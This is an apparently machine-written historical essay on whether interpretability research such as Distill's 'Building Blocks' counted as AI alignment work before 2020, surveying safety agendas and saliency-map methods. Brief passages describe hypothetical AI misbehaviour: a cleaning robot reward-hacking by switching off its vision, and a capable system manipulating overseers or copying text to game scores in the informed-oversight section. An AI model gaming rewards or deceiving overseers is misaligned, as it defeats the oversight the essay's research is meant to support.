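# Interpretability's contested standing as alignment research before 2020

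## What was disputed and the terms needed to follow it

Interpretability is research on what a trained machine-learning model has learned and how it reaches its outputs. It grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, with much of the work on neural networks that classify images. Some people counted it as work on AI alignment, the effort to make advanced AI systems pursue what their designers intend, while others treated it as work on fairness and usability, or as plain machine-learning science. This disagreement affects any estimate of how many people worked on AI risk before 2020 and what they worked on.

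*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), published that March in the online machine-learning journal Distill, is a good test case. The researchers built interactive displays of the inside of an image-classifying network. They gave three reasons for explaining what networks do: confidence about how they will behave in the real world, detection of bias, and scientific curiosity. In their last sentence they hoped that interpretability would help people build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". They also thanked several people for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential early research agenda.

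On the same day, two of the paper's authors, Chris Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan, described the work for a wider audience in Google's announcement, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018). They wrote about how networks do what they do, the art that had grown out of earlier versions of the tools, and free software for readers to try. They did not mention safety, alignment or bias, which left open what kind of research it was.

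### Inside an image classifier

The network in the article was GoogLeNet, which takes in a photograph and puts out a probability for each of 1,000 labels, such as "Labrador retriever". The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for every pixel (red, green and blue). A neuron is a small calculation on such numbers. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, the weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not:

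$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is the constant. The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation for that photograph. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with each photograph.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as inputs, the next takes the first layer's activations, and so on up to the labels. The layers between the pixels and the labels are called hidden layers. In GoogLeNet, the early hidden layers respond to edges, and the later ones respond to more elaborate shapes and to parts of objects, such as floppy ears.

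An image network also runs the same detector at every position, so it can detect an ear in the left corner or the right. The neurons that share one set of weights and differ only in position make up a channel. Olah and colleagues pictured each hidden layer as a cube, with two dimensions for position in the image and the third for channels. Each cell holds one activation. There are hundreds of channels and tens of thousands of neurons.

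Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training sets them, using gradients. A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. During training the computer works out how the network's error would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this over a large collection of labelled photographs. Interpretability researchers use the same calculation for a different purpose. They ask how the score for "Labrador retriever" would change if one activation rose, and multiply that rate by the activation itself:

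$$\text{share of neuron } i = a_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $y$ is the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 4 and each increase of 1 would raise the score by 0.5. Its share is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. This is a simple form of attribution, which assigns each input or internal unit part of the responsibility for one output. A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heatmap over the image's pixels. Olah and colleagues used the formula above in their displays but thought no attribution method was clearly right.

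A neuron's activation is a number with no label explaining what it means. In Google's announcement, Olah and Satyanarayan gave the example of learning that "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which isn't much help even to an expert. To make activations easier to understand, they paired each neuron with a picture that strongly activates it, a technique called feature visualization.

### Why the work appeared in Distill

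A cube with tens of thousands of cells, each with its own picture and its own share in 1,000 outputs, does not fit on a printed page, but Distill articles ran in a web browser. In this one, readers could point at a channel to see where in the photograph it was active and which labels it supported.

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* on 20 March 2017, with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as partners. Both worked at Google Brain, a deep-learning research group at Google, and became founding editors. They complained that existing journals and conferences could not carry interactive diagrams, so people who made them got no academic credit. In a launch post also titled *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) hoped for articles in which readers could change a model, test a hypothesis and immediately see what happened. The journal had published a few articles in 2016, before its formal launch.

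The journal stayed small. *Distill Update 2018* reported 12 papers and over a million unique readers, more than 6,000 of whom had opened the notebooks of runnable code that came with some articles. The editors also admitted that a small community brought conflicts of interest. Olah and Shan Carter had both co-written the *Building Blocks* article, and another researcher, Justin Gilmer, was acting editor for it. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), the editors described burnout among the volunteers and stopped taking new submissions that July, initially for a year, with the option of making the pause indefinite.

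The journal's stated purpose was to help people understand machine learning, so an article's publication there is not evidence for or against a connection with AI risk. Anyone who counts research from conference proceedings alone will also miss the journal's articles.

### Words that meant several things

Researchers had no settled definition of interpretability. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They also found little consensus on what it meant, although Google Scholar listed more than 20,000 publications on the subject over five years. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the word covered more than one concept. He distinguished transparency, which means understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation,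 which gives useful information about a prediction but may not reveal how the model made it. He classed saliency maps as post-hoc explanations.

Explainability (often called XAI, for "explainable AI") overlaps with both of Lipton's groups. It usually refers to giving users, affected people or regulators reasons for a system's decisions. A patient may want to know why a program flagged her scan, and she can get a satisfactory answer without anyone examining the model's weights. But many people don't distinguish explainability from interpretability. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia. Seven used the two words interchangeably, while ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. The sample is small, but Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, found the same inconsistency across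 the published literature. It is therefore risky to infer which community a paper's authors belonged to from its use of either word.

"Alignment" was the newer term. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in writing about the dangers of highly advanced future systems. Other researchers later used it for other purposes. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), published the month after the *Building Blocks* article, gives a definition that is among the narrowest. It calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". An aligned system in this sense can still make mistakes, and the definition leaves out the problem of working out which thing is right. Christiano added that alignment becomes hard to talk about when a system has very low capabilities.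 That surely applies to an image classifier such as GoogLeNet, which is not obviously trying to do anything.

The answer changes under wider definitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a working definition common in current research, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Confidence about how a network will behave in the real world easily fits this definition. Jha and colleagues distinguish three ideals that people call alignment: systems that reliably do the tasks people give them, systems that do not worsen harmful social trends, and advanced systems that do not pursue ends of their own against human interests. Detecting bias serves the second ideal, though they say a project can serve one ideal while setting back another.

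AI safety is the broader field, and its edges are disputed too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. A tool for finding bias meets that test. They concede that people in the field often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to AI safety or as something else altogether. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) makes the more usual distinction between safety and ethics, and lists interpretability as a safety approach that emerged from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). The dates do not fit that lineage very well, since researchers were already publishing saliency maps for image classifiers in 2013.

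Prosaic alignment is alignment research that assumes people will build advanced AI with methods much like today's machine learning, without new ideas about how intelligence works. If that assumption is right, studying how GoogLeNet works internally may be practice for studying a dangerous system, but the practice may be worth little if advanced AI works on quite different principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, had an agenda for something like the prosaic case. A MIRI researcher presented it in a 2016 talk, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, on the premise that future general AI might share many qualities with present-day machine learning. People who followed MIRI's work disagreed about whether the agenda was prosaic alignment.

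### Four meanings of "this is alignment research"

Some of the disagreement about interpretability comes from these shifting definitions. More of it, probably, comes from the claim itself. Someone who says that a piece of interpretability work is alignment research may mean any of the following:

- the alignment problem moved its authors to do it;
- its subject matter is alignment, whatever moved them;
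- an alignment organisation or funder paid for it;
- alignment researchers later put it to use.

Motive is the hardest of these to establish. The *Building Blocks* article grew out of displays that Alexander Mordvintsev, one of its seven authors, had built in 2015. The seven may have had different reasons for the work, and one author's later account does not establish the others' motives. Stated reasons also vary with the audience, as the two texts of March 2018 show. People at the time did not always see a need to choose one motive. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed scientific understanding, safety and ethics together as cases that call for interpretability. The organisers of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a 2017 symposium at the NIPS conference, named safe AI, AI ethics, human-computer interaction and automatic scientific discovery in one sentence as areas that interpretability would affect.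 The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats safety and curiosity as separate motives for the field.

Judging by subject matter avoids guessing at people's motives, but it brings back the problem of defining alignment. Most of the article is about how to display what a network computes. But in one passage, Olah and colleagues suggested that people might give a model feedback on how it reached a decision as well as on the decision itself, so that it learned to be right for the right reasons. That idea is close to alignment on almost any definition, though whether one passage is enough to classify the whole article is a matter of taste.

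Funding is easier to check. Google Brain, which was not an alignment organisation, supported the article. But employers can change while a line of research continues. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the next major stage of Olah's work, which began to appear in March 2020, as a series by OpenAI researchers, some of whom then moved to Anthropic. Classifying research by employer could count one stage of the same programme as alignment research but not another. It would also require deciding first whether a company that builds AI systems and also employs safety researchers is an alignment organisation.

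Classifying work as alignment research by its later use has the opposite problem of counting too much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* includes work from as early as 1986 in the history of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal mechanisms, much of which is now motivated by safety. If work counts whenever safety researchers eventually build on it, then some research from 1986 was alignment research, and more of it could come to count as safety researchers build on it.

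The phrase "mechanistic interpretability" is similarly ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of it, two technical and two cultural. In the narrower cultural use, the label depends on which community a paper's authors came from, so two papers with the same method can get different labels.

The choice of meaning greatly affects historical claims. Since OpenAI released its large language model GPT-3 in 2020, people have argued about how much of the AI risk field was working on neural networks before then. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the field had 50 researchers and 10 of them, or 20%, worked on neural networks. Adding 20 interpretability researchers who all worked on neural networks raises the share to 30 out of 70, or 43%, although nobody has done any additional work. Counting every author in the literature that Doshi-Velez and Kim surveyed would add far more people than the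 original 50. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such boundaries also influence what researchers read, who works with whom, and which people the public and politicians treat as experts.

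## Transparency in AI risk writing and research agendas, 2008 to early 2017

Well before *Distill* existed, people who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI wanted systems that humans could inspect. They usually called this property transparency, but they meant different things by it, and few of them were asking anyone to study trained neural networks.

In 2008 and 2009, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence discussed the field's long-term future. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) quotes some of its conclusions. The panelists were mostly sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying how complex computational systems behave. Such research could involve looking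 inside a system, or only testing it more thoroughly from outside.

### A rejected mortgage applicant

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a fuller argument. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford and Yudkowsky a researcher at MIRI, and both were known for writing about machines more intelligent than humans. The chapter was in circulation by September 2011, when Pendleton (2011) described it in a blog post, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. The published version came out online in July 2014 (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2014).

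They begin by imagining a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues, alleging racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible, because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. But approvals of black applicants have been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

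Whether anyone can find out why an algorithm made a decision depends on its type. A decision tree applies a series of tests to information about an applicant, and each result leads to another test or to a decision. An auditor can read the tests, and may discover that the algorithm uses addresses to pick out people who were born or used to live in poor areas. In a neural network, the same information may be spread over thousands of unlabelled weights. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought it might be nearly impossible to explain such a network's decisions. They concluded that algorithms should be "transparent to inspection", and listed this with other social requirements such as predictability and having someone to hold responsible.

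One of the early arguments for transparency in AI risk writing was about fairness. It concerned harm to loan applicants and did not involve advanced AI. Later debates about a legal right to explanation were concerned with similar people.

The chapter then turns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, and uses Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, as an example. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its individual moves, because a machine limited to moves they would have chosen could not have played better than they did. They could be confident only that its moves would tend towards winning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected the same difficulty with an AGI, over a far wider range of situations. Engineers could not check its behaviour in all of them, so they would have to "verify what the system is trying to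 do". Inspecting its design might show that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical, even if nobody could predict which solution it would find.

This second argument is about safety, and it is close to Christiano's later definition of alignment, which also depends on what a system is trying to do. The chapter therefore covers both fairness and safety, but neither part contains a proposal for research on the insides of neural networks. The mortgage example supports using a different kind of algorithm, and the AGI argument supports building a system that reasons about ethics from the start.

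### Transparency against capability

In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the organization, described what he called a common view about choosing between kinds of algorithm. On this view, testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but testers cannot try every possible input. Inspecting the system's workings gives people further ways to check it. But the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. Neural networks, for example, usually predict better than decision trees and simple linear formulas but are harder to interpret. Muehlhauser argued that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, especially AGI.

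The most transparent methods in his comparison were logical ones, in which programmers write a system's knowledge as statements with exact meanings. Engineers can formally verify some of these systems, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. They have used formal verification on flight controls and pacemakers. But a proof protects only against hazards that the specification's writers foresaw, and verification is slow. In one frequently cited software project, developers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

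Muehlhauser concluded that people who want future AI to be safe could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque methods more transparent. The second suggestion describes most of the interpretability research that followed, but in 2013 he had little of it to cite. He mentioned what he called fairly primitive techniques for extracting readable rules from neural networks. In a footnote, he added the idea behind feature visualization, taken from Ng (2011), that one can learn what part of a network does by asking which inputs would activate it most.

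He also had doubts about the common view. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a probabilistic network with 200 nodes, but he did not know whether this would hold with 100,000 of each. He was unsure whether labels such as "logic-based" reliably predict transparency, and he asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the display people use to inspect it. The 2018 article *Building Blocks* in effect addressed this last question, since its displays made the network easier to explore without changing it. In another footnote, he observed that a complete copy of a human brain in a computer would still be mostly a black box, even though people could search every bit of it. GoogLeNet is also mostly a black box, even though anyone with the file can read its weights.

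Muehlhauser announced the post on the forum LessWrong under the same title, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, and said he wanted to start a discussion of which parts of the common view were wrong or did not apply well to AGI. Some commenters discussed Haskell, a programming language with strict automatic checks, and software that checks proofs. These tools help with code that people write but do little to explain weights set by training.

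Two months later, one participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) said that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning" and narrower AI algorithms. Someone who put safety first would build something very different. This is a problem for a strategy of favouring transparent methods, because developers in a hurry could ignore them. If AGI was likely to come from machine learning, making opaque methods more transparent was the more useful half of Muehlhauser's suggestion.

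### The research priorities of 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in 2015. The priorities that Russell and colleagues drafted with input from its attendees became the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures. They divided the technical work of making AI robust into verification, validity, security and control. A verification theorem, they explained, has this form:

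$$\text{environment satisfies } \phi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviour satisfies } \psi$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world and $\psi$ for their requirements. Even if such a proof is correct, the system can still do harm if $\phi$ is false or $\psi$ is a bad requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner required to clean up as much dirt as possible can meet that requirement by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Work on validity is meant to catch such failures.

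The formula concerns only what a system does, and none of the priorities is to inspect what a trained system has learned. The word "transparency" comes up in a question about autonomous weapons, where it means openness in public debate. The nearest item is a long-term question about how a system's learned representations of human concepts would carry over to radically new situations. A natural way to start would be to look for those representations inside a network, but researchers could also study the question entirely through tests of behaviour. Russell and colleagues said little work of either kind existed.

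The Institute also made research grants that year. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) acknowledge one of these grants, which supported Paul Christiano, one of the paper's six authors. They also thank Google Brain, where three of the six worked. The paper therefore cannot be clearly classified by its funding, since it had money from an AI risk organisation and support from a company's machine-learning laboratory.

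### One line in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The paper is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They thought it more productive to discuss practical problems in current machine learning than extreme scenarios about superintelligence. They illustrate their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
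- **Avoiding reward hacking:** if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it can switch off its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check each decision.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Robustness to distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

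The first two problems arise when designers choose the wrong objective. In the third, the objective is right but is impractical to evaluate often. The last two arise during learning, from poor or insufficient data.

Transparency appears near the end of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", in a section on related efforts. Amodei and colleagues list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, with one question for each. For transparency, they ask how people can understand what complicated machine-learning systems are doing. They give four citations, two of them to work on visualizing neural networks that Chris Olah had written or co-written in 2015. Olah and Amodei contributed equally to the paper, so Olah had helped write a safety agenda that listed his own line of research with privacy and fairness, outside its five main problems.

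Transparency's absence from the five problems does not show that he and his co-authors thought it fell outside safety research. The paper lists it among six topics under the heading "Related Problems in Safety" and calls research on them urgent and promising. The five problems also classify accidents by how they happen, and opacity isn't a cause of that kind. For example, a robot does not break a vase because its designers cannot read its weights. Transparency would fit better as a method for dealing with the problems.

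Amodei and colleagues discussed methods at length but hardly used transparency. They suggest ten approaches to reward hacking, and none involves examining what a trained network has learned. One of them, the trip wire, is a weakness that designers plant so that they can tell when an agent exploits it, which detects cheating through behaviour alone. In the part on distributional shift, they worry that networks make confident mistakes without warning, and the remedies they discuss are mainly statistical. The word "transparency" appears twice in these discussions, both times about how an agent conducts itself. The first use means that an observer could work out an agent's goal from its actions. In the second, an agent that rarely receives its true reward has a reason to be open with users, because their reactions help it predict that reward.

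The 2025 review *Mind the Gap!* therefore gives a lot of weight to one line when it lists interpretability among the safety approaches that emerged from this paper. Olah later made a much more direct safety case for his research.

### Informed oversight

Until 2016, MIRI concentrated on mathematical and philosophical questions about very advanced AI. That year, Jessica Taylor and colleagues there wrote an agenda on machine learning, which included a problem they called informed oversight. Richard Mallah summarised it in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). The problem is how to train a system by reward so that its actions help an overseer judge its performance accurately. This is harder with a very capable system, which might manipulate its supervisors or get around their checks.

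Scalable oversight, in the sense of *Concrete Problems*, is mainly about how much time and effort an evaluation takes, while informed oversight is about whether the overseer knows enough to make one. Suppose a program writes essays and a teacher scores them. The program copies a passage from a book the teacher has never seen and gets a high score. Spending longer on each essay may not help the teacher notice the copying, and every high score trains the program to copy more.

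One possible remedy is to train a system to produce both an answer and a report that helps people evaluate the answer. The essay-writing program would then have to say where its passage came from. But the same system produces the report and the essay, so the teacher needs some reason to believe the report. Inspecting how the program produced the essay could provide one. Mallah made this connection, writing that sufficiently transparent reinforcement learners, meaning systems that learn from reward, might open practical approaches to informed oversight.

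Taylor and colleagues connected understanding a system's workings to a central problem of alignment more specifically than any of the earlier texts had. If the overseer cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training will reinforce the wrong thing. But their question was about training, and tools for looking inside a network were one possible way to answer it.

### Monitoring in the landscape of January 2017

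Mallah prepared his landscape for the Institute's Beneficial AI 2017 conference and last edited it on 2 January. He drew on the 2015 priorities, *Concrete Problems* and two MIRI agendas, and aimed for a comprehensive map of the field. He placed interpretability under monitoring, which is part of oversight, which is in turn part of control. The first two of the seven monitoring topics are "Transparency of Whiteboxes" and "Interpretability of Blackboxes".

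Mallah defined white boxes as algorithms that people can examine from the inside. He called visualizing what neural networks have learned a large need and put it in this category. He defined black boxes as systems whose individual decisions are inscrutable, though their operators can still learn which features of an input mattered most, or how a different input would have changed the decision. He put heatmaps computed from gradients in this second category. His scheme therefore separates pictures of what a network has learned from some kinds of saliency map, even when researchers make both from the same network.

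Some of this work is better suited to monitoring than the rest. An operator supervising a running system wants to know why it just made a particular decision, and a heatmap is at least an attempt to answer that. Research into what a network has learned in general can be done long before anyone uses the network, and its results may be useless to an operator who has seconds to decide.

Mallah also returned to the trade-off that Muehlhauser had discussed in MIRI's 2013 post. Muehlhauser had mostly compared one kind of algorithm with another, while Mallah imagined a single system that could shift between accuracy and interpretability and would explain itself more fully when a decision was risky or uncertain. He also warned that explanations could create security problems, since someone might learn to game them.

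Monitoring takes up less than two of the landscape's 36 pages of text, which is still more than it received in the 2015 priorities or in *Concrete Problems* (2016). The landscape was also early to cover it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) starts its account of AI safety from the problems in *Concrete Problems* and credits a 2022 survey with widening the field to include monitoring.

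The 2017 conference also produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of commitments for AI research. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means of Advanced AI Systems*, Bill Hibbard argued that developers should disclose what their systems were for and how they worked, even if they lost a competitive advantage by doing so. This kind of transparency is a duty of organisations, and a company could publish a network's purpose, design and weights without anyone understanding what the network had learned.

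In these texts, AI risk writers wanted transparency as a property of good systems or as an aid to some other task. They seldom treated it as a research programme of its own, with open problems and ways to measure progress. By contrast, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (November 2017) turned four other topics from *Concrete Problems* (side effects, reward gaming, distributional shift and safe exploration) into simulated environments for testing learning agents. Both algorithms in the paper learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but failed where that reward did not capture what the designers wanted. Transparency had no comparable test, and how well a person understands a network is much harder to score than how often an agent breaks a vase.

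## Saliency maps and attribution methods, 2013 to 2018

While AI risk writers were asking for transparency in general terms, computer vision researchers were making heatmaps showing which parts of an image a classifier responded to. Between 2013 and 2017 they published many methods for making these maps, for uses such as locating objects, finding bugs and helping users decide what to trust. The methods often produced different maps for the same photograph, and nobody had a correct map to compare them with. In late 2017 researchers at Google Brain began publishing tests of the maps, and several popular methods did badly.

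### Gradients and the location of an object

If a classifier's score for a label were a weighted sum of the pixels, anyone could read each pixel's importance from its weight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, extended this idea to deep networks. A deep network's score is much more complicated than a weighted sum, but for very small changes to one photograph it behaves almost like one. The weights are then the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels:

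$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for label $c$ and $I_0$ is the photograph. To make a map, the computer runs the photograph through the network, then works backwards once to find the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel's three colour values. The map shows the largest absolute value of the three, so a pixel is bright if a small change to it would change the score a lot.

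Simonyan and colleagues wanted to find the "spatial support" for a classifier's label, meaning where in the photograph the evidence for it lies. They expected the most influential pixels to be on the object. They added some further processing and entered the method in a 2013 contest to draw boxes around objects. It got 46.4% of test images wrong with five guesses per image, against 29.9% for the winner. That was respectable for a network trained only on labels, without any marked locations. But the contest did not test whether the map faithfully showed how the network reached its label, since a map that found objects for some unrelated reason would have scored just as well.

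In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a cruder method than computing gradients. They covered part of the image and measured how the classifier's output changed. This tests the effect of removing whatever was in that patch, whereas a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. Their stated purpose was engineering. They wrote that researchers who don't know how these networks work can improve them only by trial and error.

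Raw gradient maps look noisy, so researchers tried to clean them up. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation, from 2014, changes the backward pass itself, replacing any negative gradient that reaches a neuron on its way back to the pixels with zero. The method became popular because its maps are sharp, with clear outlines of eyes, ears and fur. It later became the best-known method to fail the tests.

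### LIME and users' trust

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, were mainly concerned with users. People will not use a model they do not trust, they argued, and should not act on a medical prediction on blind faith. Their method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works with any classifier because it never looks inside. For an image, the steps are:

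1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives the label.
4. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts those probabilities from which patches are present, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original.
5. Show the user the few patches with the largest weights.

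The fourth step minimises this error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for an altered copy $z$, and $g(z')$ is the simple formula's prediction from the list of remaining patches. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ is large for copies close to the original image $x$. The full method also penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting how many patches the explanation may use.

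In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph contained snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may come from taking a second look.

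In another experiment, the classifier sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the original test but got 69.0% on the web pages. When online workers without machine-learning expertise compared explanations of the two versions, most picked the one that did better on the web pages. The original classifier's failure is much the same problem as distributional shift in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but Ribeiro and colleagues presented it as a question of whether to trust a product.

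LIME can explain an image's classification only in terms of the patches it switches on and off, so it cannot show why a classifier calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Its reliance on randomly altered copies of the image is another weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME's simple formula.

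### Grad-CAM and perturbation

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Grad-CAM* that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. They wanted a map that changed with the label, so they took it from the last convolutional layer. This is the last layer whose neurons still have positions in the image, and its channels respond to fairly complex features such as parts of objects.

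Grad-CAM first gives each channel one weight, the average of the score's gradient over all positions in that channel. It then adds up the channels' activations at each position, using those weights, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $y$ is the score. Suppose that for the label "dog" an ear channel has weight 0.5 and a wheel channel has weight −0.2. At a position where the ear channel's activation is 4 and the wheel channel's is 0, the map shows 2. Where the ear channel's activation is 0 and the wheel channel's is 3, the total is −0.6, which the map shows as 0. Grad-CAM's calculation is close to the activation-times-gradient formula in the *Building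 Blocks* displays, but it averages the gradient before multiplying.

The Grad-CAM map is coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for some common networks. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged it to the size of the photograph and multiplied it by the guided backpropagation map. They called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

Selvaraju and colleagues gave transparency a different purpose at each of three stages of AI. When AI is much weaker than people, explanations help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they help users decide how far to trust it. When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, they help the machine teach people to make better decisions. Of the purposes stated in these attribution papers, this last one comes closest to addressing advanced AI, but it has little to do with danger. Selvaraju and colleagues hoped to learn from such a machine, whereas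 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used their chess example to ask how anyone could check one.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, complained that most existing maps were intuitive but unclear in meaning. Like LIME, their method alters the input and learns a separate explanation for each image. They wanted to know what a classifier "has learned to do and how it does it", and concentrated mainly on the first question. They wrote that answering the second would require investigating the network's internal mechanisms, which is what the circuits researchers attempted a few years later. Attribution methods mostly stayed with the first question, and usually answered it for one image at a time.

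### Integrated gradients and the flat function

When a heatmap looks wrong, the method may have failed, or the network may be using the wrong pixels. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) could not find any experiment that reliably distinguished the two. One existing test measured how much of the map fell inside a box drawn by hand around the object. But a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, and then an accurate map should highlight the leaf too. The three authors instead listed properties that any good method should have and designed a method that had them.

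Two of the properties, sensitivity and implementation invariance, were basic. Sensitivity requires a method to give a feature a nonzero attribution when an input differs from a reference input only in that feature and the network's outputs for the two inputs differ. Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same attributions for any two networks that produce the same output for every input, even if they work differently inside.

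Plain gradients violate sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues showed this with a network of one neuron and one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

At the baseline, $x = 0$, the function $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ outputs 0. At $x = 2$, $1 - x$ is −1, which the neuron turns into 0, so the output is 1. Since $x$ is the only input, $x$ must be responsible for the increase. But the function is flat from $x = 1$ onward, so its gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, and a gradient map gives $x$ no share of the increase. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0.

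Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline, which for photographs is usually a black image. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image brightens from black to the full photograph. In the one-neuron example, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance from the baseline, $2 - 0$, gives a share of 1, which equals the rise in the output. For a real network, the computer approximates the integral by adding up the gradients at 20 to 300 points.

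This exact match is an instance of a third property, completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The shares attributed to the input's features always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. This helps someone who needs to account for a number, such as an insurance premium calculated from a customer's credit record.

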